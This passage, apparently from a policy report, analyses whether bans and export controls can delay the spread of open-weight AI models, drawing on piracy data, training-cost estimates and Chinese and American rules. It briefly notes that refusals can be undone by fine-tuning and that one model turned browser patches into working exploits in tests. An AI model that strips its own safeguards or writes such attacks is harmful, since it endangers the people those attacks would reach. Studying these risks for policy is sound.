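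By all of these measurements, a new open model is several months behind a model that the public can rent. An ordinary user who obeys a ban therefore loses less than a film fan who gives up piracy and has no other way to see the film. Users who need to keep their data on their own machines or alter the model lose more.

### How quickly users move on

By yaroslavvb's count, 23 of the 324 open models on the list in June 2026 had outperformed every earlier open model. The list starts with models from 2023, so a new model has taken the lead about every six to eight weeks. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed DeepSeek-V3.2 eight weeks after DeepSeek released it, and K2.6 passed K2.5 twelve weeks later. Kimi K3 was Moonshot's newest open model for 101 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it.

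Some users take time to switch when a better model appears. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, published a study of its traffic in December 2025. Two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the traffic to open models in the first half of that year, but by the end of the year no open model had more than a quarter. About 40 per cent of people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, and most other groups of users left faster. If people left at a steady rate, 40 per cent remaining after five months would mean that the group halved in just under four months.

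OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of a program, so they probably switch faster than most people. A company that has tested a model for months and built software around it has a reason to keep using it, as does someone who has collected adapters for one base model.

Users may also stay with models longer as the models become good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated, but a company has less reason to replace a model that already does the work it needs, so past turnover may overstate how fast K3 will lose its users.

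### What a delay is worth

Suppose that a model's value to its users falls by half every *h* months, because rivals keep improving. If an enforcer holds the model back for *d* months, then:

share of lifetime value denied = 1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)

The value that users can still get from the model also halves every *h* months, so 2^(−*d*/*h*) of it remains after *d* months. With a half-life of six months, a three-month delay removes 1 − 2^(−0.5), or 29 per cent, of that value.

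| Half-life of the model's value | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 6 months | 11% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 12 months | 6% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

A short delay in public access achieves little unless the model's half-life is also short. Meta's LLaMA leaked a week after Meta announced it. With a half-life of six months, the model would have lost less than 3 per cent of its value in that week.

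By the same reasoning, a later ban denies people less of a model's value, because it cannot undo the use they have already had. If the half-life is six months and a ban permanently cuts use by 80 per cent, a ban three months after release denies 57 per cent of the lifetime value, but a ban after a year denies only 20 per cent.

The formula assumes that a model is worth most on the day it comes out. K3 was hard to run at first, and uploaders needed time to make smaller copies. If a model's value rises for a few months before it falls, an early delay deprives users of less value than the formula predicts. Users may also put off their plans until they can get the model, in which case a delay postpones some of the value instead of destroying it.

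### Evidence from games and films

Many game publishers pay to delay piracy of their PC games by protecting them with Denuvo, a copy-protection system that crackers often break eventually. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. He compared the revenue of cracked games with that of similar uncracked games. Publishers rarely disclose sales, so he estimated them from the number of players and user reviews, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

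WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that the loss depended mainly on when the game was cracked. A game cracked in its release week earned about 20 per cent less in total than it would have if the protection had held. The loss was about 5 per cent for a crack after six weeks and almost nothing after 12 weeks. By then a game was earning so little that Volckmann thinks publishers could remove Denuvo with minimal losses, according to Heise's *Games*.

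These figures fit the delay formula. A fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent in about six weeks is two halvings, so the half-life is about three weeks. At that rate the loss at 12 weeks would be just over 1 per cent, close to what Volckmann found. Three data points cannot prove that a game's value halves this regularly, but they do show that imperfect protection can be worth having. A publisher that earns most of its money in the first three months only needs the protection to last that long. Freedom to Tinker's 2002 argument that copy protection must be perfect, because one unlocked copy serves everybody, applies to a game's whole lifetime rather than to those months.

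The timing of piracy also matters for films. *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy* (Ma et al., 2014) used data from a file-sharing site to compare films that leaked before their cinema release with films that leaked afterwards. It estimated that an early leak reduced box-office revenue by 19.1 per cent on average. Pirates copied the films in both groups, so this is the loss from the early date alone. The estimate depends on how well the researchers allowed for other differences between the two groups, because films do not leak at random.

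A banned model probably loses its value over months rather than weeks, so a delay helps an enforcer less than it helps a game publisher, who gains a great deal from a few extra weeks. The publisher also has an easier goal, because it only needs people to buy the game instead of copying it. An enforcer who fears what a model can do is no better off when people pay for it.

### Old models keep their abilities

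Programmers compare the models on offer before choosing one, so a model loses commercial value when a rival improves. The model can still do everything it could before. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate needs only a model that can make one, and a model that can do so today will still be able to in 2036.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect is that training a model to any given level of ability costs less, so more organisations can afford to do it. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders use the same savings to train better models than anyone has before. The performance effect makes old models less attractive, but the danger from a given ability depends on how many people have it.

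A lag of several months therefore gives only limited reassurance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Yet in tests that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks that needed one click from the victim. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

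Anyone who keeps GLM-5.3 can try the same attack on next year's fixes, however capable the best models are by then. The attack gets harder only if the defenders change something, for example if Firefox's developers deliver fixes sooner or use a newer model to find the flaws before attackers do.

Supporters of open models argue that defenders will do that. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company depends on developers publishing their models. Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than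 a hospital can replace its computer systems.

Both arguments partly hold in cyber security, where defenders can protect millions of people with one update but cannot make everybody install it. The lag helps defenders because they can use the strongest closed models before open ones catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. An enforcer who delays an open model by three months gives them three more months, which helps only if they use the time.

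Newer models do much less to protect people from some other harms. A better image model does not help the victim of a fake nude. In biology, new vaccines and better screening could eventually reduce the danger from a model that helps people make a pathogen, but both take years. For harms like these, the model's value to a criminal falls very slowly. If that value has a half-life of ten years, a three-month delay denies the criminal less than 2 per cent of it. The delay still prevents three months of misuse, but an enforcer cannot rely on the model going out of date.

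### Fewer copies, but more models to ban

As a banned model becomes obsolete, fewer people store and share it. By the earlier torrent formula, this also increases the time with no complete copy online. Suppose the model starts with five new seeders a week, each seeder stays for a week, and interest halves every six months.

| Time since the ban | New seeders a week | Time with no complete copy online |
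|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | Under 1% |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 8% |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 29% |
| 18 months | 0.6 | 54% |

Without a ban, an old model can stay on Hugging Face for years even if hardly anyone downloads it. Once a ban removes that copy, the model survives only if people keep their own copies. K3 takes up 1.56 TB, and many people will prefer to use that space for K3.1 Pro. A 14 GB model takes up little space, so small models should survive much longer. A criminal group that expects to need a model can save it before the ban, so obsolescence mainly helps an enforcer who only wants to stop ordinary use.

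Enforcers also have to start again with each new release. If a government had taken six months from K3's release to assess and ban it, K3.1 Pro would have been out for almost three months when the ban took effect. At the pace yaroslavvb recorded, three or four new open models would take the lead in that time. A ban on every model that reaches a certain level of dangerous ability would avoid the need for a new law each time, but somebody would still have to test each new leading model.

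A newer legal model can help enforce a ban or defeat its purpose, depending on why the government banned the old one. If the United States banned K3 because it distrusted the Chinese company behind it, an equally good American open model would make it easy for users to comply, and Amazon's Ergo might be good enough for some of them. If the government banned K3 because of what it could do, a legal model with the same abilities would make the ban pointless. The government would then have to extend the ban to each new model that reached K3's level, including smaller ones that need less hardware. Judging by Epoch's study of gaming cards, such a ban could soon have to cover models that people run at home.

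## The small number of organisations that can make a leading model

An enforcer would do better to stop developers from publishing models than to ban each new model after its release. This is realistic for large models because few organisations can train them, and nearly all of these organisations publish under their own names.

### Who publishes near the frontier

No agreed list exists of organisations that can make a leading model, and the count depends on the threshold used. The table lists organisations that published a model with at least 500 billion weights in 2025 or 2026. Most of the model sizes appear earlier. Those for Xiaomi and Meituan come from ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, which puts both companies' largest models near or above a trillion weights.

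| Organisation | Country | Example | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion |
| Ant Group | China | Ling-1T | 1 trillion |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo series | About 1 trillion |
| Meituan | China | LongCat series | About 1 trillion |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-5 series | About 750 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | R1 | 671 billion |
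| Amazon | United States | Ergo | 1.1 trillion |
| NVIDIA | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion |

That makes ten organisations, seven of them Chinese. Size is only a rough guide to ability, so a count by ability might add a few more, such as MiniMax, Tencent and OpenAI, which published a model of about 120 billion weights in 2025. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November 2026 and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

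The best Chinese models trail the leading closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in late November the top Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, while the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

Chinese companies publish their best models partly because they are short of money and customers. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, and free weights win them users abroad. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The institute, a conservative think tank, complains that developers cannot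 plan around American open releases because they are one-off events. It wants Congress to give AI companies some antitrust protection if they commit to publishing capable models regularly. One government may therefore try to increase the number of model makers while another tries to reduce it.

### What one training run costs

DeepSeek published unusually full figures for V3, the base model from which it made R1. A common rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs:

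operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each token, every active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass. The backward pass, which calculates the corrections to the weights, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The company used 2,048 of NVIDIA's H800 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. At its assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million.

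In January 2025, a DeepSeek model said to have cost $6 million wiped almost $600 billion off NVIDIA's market value in one day. The $6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research, experiments and salaries that a newcomer would have to pay for before attempting a run of its own.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, six times DeepSeek-V3's total, ChinaTalk reports. At V3's efficiency and chip rental price, such a run would take 17 million chip-hours, or nearly 8,000 chips for three months, and cost about $34 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $170 million. These figures are rough because newer chips do more work per dollar, but they show why so few organisations can make a leading model. Thousands of good chips are also hard to get in China, and the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI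 computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours.

### Known companies instead of hidden crackers

Enforcers had no reason to restrain the makers of films and programs, so they went after the people who leaked their work. One group, DrinkOrDie, put Windows 95 online about two weeks before Microsoft released it. Its members used nicknames to hide their identities. American customs agents and police in several other countries raided them in December 2001, after an investigation of more than a year, but other groups kept cracking programs. DeCSS was even harder to prevent, because the studios learned of its programmers only after they had finished it.

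Moonshot and Amazon publish weights under their own names because they want people to use their models. They have offices, staff, bank accounts and contracts for thousands of chips, so a government that objects can identify and contact them before they publish anything.

A government may not want to make that call. In a speech on 17 July 2026, Chinese president Xi Jinping said that the world must "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi's next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster concluded in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

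### China's draft export controls

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests.

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
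|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | At least 10²⁶ operations | None released by 20 October |
| Size | At least 2 trillion weights | Four, including Kimi K3 |
| Ability | Among the world's top ten | Unclear |

The core technology includes the weights, the main intermediate versions saved during training, the source code, and the methods for training the model and running it efficiently.

The computing threshold is the same as the one in a 2023 American executive order and a Californian law, but it works poorly for Chinese models. The rule of thumb above counts only the 104 billion active weights in Kimi K3. The size test does cover K3, but a company could avoid it by designing a model with slightly fewer than two trillion weights. If Zhipu's claim for GLM-5.4 is right, the company would lose little by doing so.

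The top-ten test is the hardest to avoid and to apply. According to ChinaTalk, it would use public rankings of overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, but the draft does not name the rankings. Rankings often differ, and a fairly weak model could qualify just by being popular.

Some exports would be illegal even with a licence. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, these include technology for AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and keeps changing the code to escape detection. They also include models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data.

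The draft exempts technology that is already public, so K3's weights would stay outside the rules. An American rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the most capable models' weights but, like the draft, exempted published ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The US government dropped that rule four months later. Neither government tried to recall weights that anyone could download. The American exemption also covered future open releases, but under the draft a Chinese company would need a licence before each new release that met one of the tests.

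That licence would be easy to get, at least at first. In answers reproduced by IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry said it would issue automatic licences for open-source releases more or less on filing. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and APIs, but a company that installed one on a customer's servers abroad would normally need a licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who found it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice.

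An automatic licence would not stop any company from publishing a leading model, but every company would have to tell the government first. The ministry could then make licences harder to get without having to find the makers or pass a new law. Thorbecke writes of the proposal in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but "is making clear that it can".

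### What has happened since October

One part of the announcement took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a Chinese law firm's guide, gives licensing model weights as an example of an export they must register. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

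Registration has not stopped companies from releasing weights. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases by 22 October, according to an account linked to China's state broadcaster, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The account had an obvious interest in reassuring foreign users, but Moonshot also published K3.1 Pro, which is well over the size threshold, in early November.

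The public consultation ended on 15 November. On 20 November, Akin still described the licences as a proposal and the scope of registration as unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes them the same way, though the law firm may have written it before posting it on 3 December. Until the final list appears, companies have a reason to quickly release models that would later need a licence.

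Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Alibaba had launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done much the same with K3.1 Pro. Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM-5.3 before publishing it in August, and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

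The draft cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhipu acted two months before the ministries published it. Alibaba had already kept the weights of several top models to itself, and it can charge for a model that nobody else can run. Tencent and Moonshot may have been worried by attacks like those in 14 countries that the security company CrowdStrike traced to hackers using a DeepSeek model. Still, all these decisions came after months of official warnings about AI risks, and Chinese companies have good reason to avoid a quarrel with the ministry that will issue their licences.

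Removing an ability before release protects better against misuse than training a model to refuse. Someone with the weights can undo refusals with a little fine-tuning, but if the developer left cyber attacks out of the training data, the user has to supply that knowledge. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that this was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. A model that programs well already has much of what it needs to learn to attack programs.

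### The American order to Anthropic

A government has even more power over the maker of a closed model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

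The order left customers with nothing to run, because they had never had the weights. It also cut off American customers, whom the department had not targeted, because a rule based on nationality was too hard to apply. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from the Shenzhen government.

Critics of the order pointed to two releases by other makers that week. Zhipu published GLM-5.2 the next day, and the city of Rio de Janeiro released an open model the day after that, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. The timing is less convincing evidence against the order than it seems, because Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order existed. GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the models it supposedly replaced. But neither release needed US permission, and an order to an American company could not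 have delayed them.

### Reaching foreign makers through their chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which gives the United States a way to slow developers in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

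According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November. Better defences against distillation had already helped to delay it, and the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027. These estimates come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and some of the delay may have ordinary causes.

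Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation mainly slow the later training that developers use for intermediate releases, whereas limits on computing power affect the long first stage that a new flagship needs. That would explain why Zhipu could release GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model, while GLM-5.5 was late.

The rule will affect some makers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while others train on a mixture of NVIDIA and Chinese chips. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend chips. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, this American control will be much less effective.

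### How many makers have to hold back

Even if a government can influence some makers, a dangerous ability gets out as soon as one of them publishes a model that has it. Suppose *n* makers could each produce such a model, and each holds it back with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

probability that nobody publishes = *p*ⁿ

If eight makers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of withholding an ability, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. At least one of them is therefore more likely than not to release it.

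| Makers | Each holds back at 90% | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

Real makers differ in *p*, and the least careful one matters most. If nine makers each have a 99 per cent chance of holding back and the tenth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that nobody publishes is 18 per cent. If the nine were certain to hold back, it would rise only to 20 per cent, so an enforcer should put nearly all its effort into the tenth.

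Makers in the same country are not independent either, because the same rule applies to all of them. Suppose a national rule has a 90 per cent chance of holding for every maker in the country, and otherwise fails for all of them. These are the results for the ten makers in the first table.

| Who decides | Calculation | Nobody publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten makers separately | 0.9¹⁰ | 35% |
| China for its seven, the other three separately | 0.9 × 0.9³ | 66% |
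| China, the United States and Mistral | 0.9³ | 73% |
| China and the United States jointly, and Mistral | 0.9² | 81% |

Most of the gain comes from the Chinese rule, because it replaces seven separate decisions with one. This is why China's draft matters much more to open weights than its automatic licences suggest. But the calculation holds only if Beijing wants to hold the ability back. If Beijing decides that a model is good for China's influence abroad, all seven makers are free to publish, and the result depends on how many of them want to.

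The formula also leaves out the makers' influence on one another and the passage of time. Makers watch one another, and a company whose rivals hold back has more to gain by publishing, because users who want open weights have nowhere else to go. Restraint is therefore less stable than it would be if makers decided independently. The enforcer's chance of success also falls over time. If the 73 per cent in the table were the probability that no maker publishes in one year, and the risk were the same every year, the probability that none publishes in three years would be 39 per cent.

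### Cheaper training and more makers

More organisations can also produce a model with a given ability as training gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from about five to 14 months. If that pace continued, matching today's $34 million run would cost about $12 million after one year, $4 million after two and $1.5 million after three, not counting savings from cheaper chips. After two years it would take less computing than DeepSeek used for V3. Many universities, medium-sized companies and governments could manage that if they could hire people with the expertise.

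If the number of organisations able to make a leading model doubled each year, the ten in the first table would become 40 after two years. If each had a 90 per cent chance of withholding its weights, the chance that nobody published would fall from 35 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of withholding them, the chance that none of the 40 published would be only 67 per cent. Distillation may make the number of capable organisations grow faster.

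Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that laboratories short of chips are already adapting with more efficient algorithms and better-designed models. Its example is DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive open models even though export controls limited its computing power.

An enforcer concerned with the newest models may face only a few makers for many years, because the biggest spenders use savings in training costs to build more capable models. But those savings also let more organisations build a model with a given ability, such as writing working attacks on a web browser, so the list of makers for that ability stays short only for a while.

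### Whether release would simply move abroad

Khawam thinks American export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only at certain points. *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle*, a Dog Shirt Daily newsletter that summarises his argument, names two such points, the supply of computing power and services that help users customise models. Controls on the weights themselves face legal and practical obstacles. Khawam also expects open models to remain widely available whatever the United States does.

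An article on Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed once open releases have spread innovation around the world. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* warns that sweeping American restrictions could push allies to develop AI independently and make it harder to track where models go.

For the largest models, the evidence from late 2026 fits Khawam's view better than the sceptics'. Moonshot could not just move its work to another country, because the new rule restricted the computing it had rented abroad. According to The Business Times, the company is now trying to rent more in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. It may find enough, but it expects to lose months, and the leading closed models will have improved by the time it recovers. The sceptics have the stronger case for smaller models, since a few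 hundred chips are easy to find in many countries.

Moving the company itself is also difficult. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed, and the October announcement now requires registration whenever control of listed Chinese technology passes to a foreign owner. The rules do much less to control what researchers know. An engineer who leaves Moonshot for a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi cannot legally take the weights, but will remember how the team trained them.

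Open releases can also shift to other countries without any developers relocating. While Zhipu's flagship was running late, Mistral and Amazon each published a model with about a trillion weights. Shivam reports that in March 2026 NVIDIA formed a coalition with Mistral, the Indian company Sarvam and others to develop open frontier models. NVIDIA sells chips to people who run such models, so it benefits when more of them are released. A partner that could never afford a large training run alone can contribute data or staff to a shared one, and China's licences would not apply to the resulting model.
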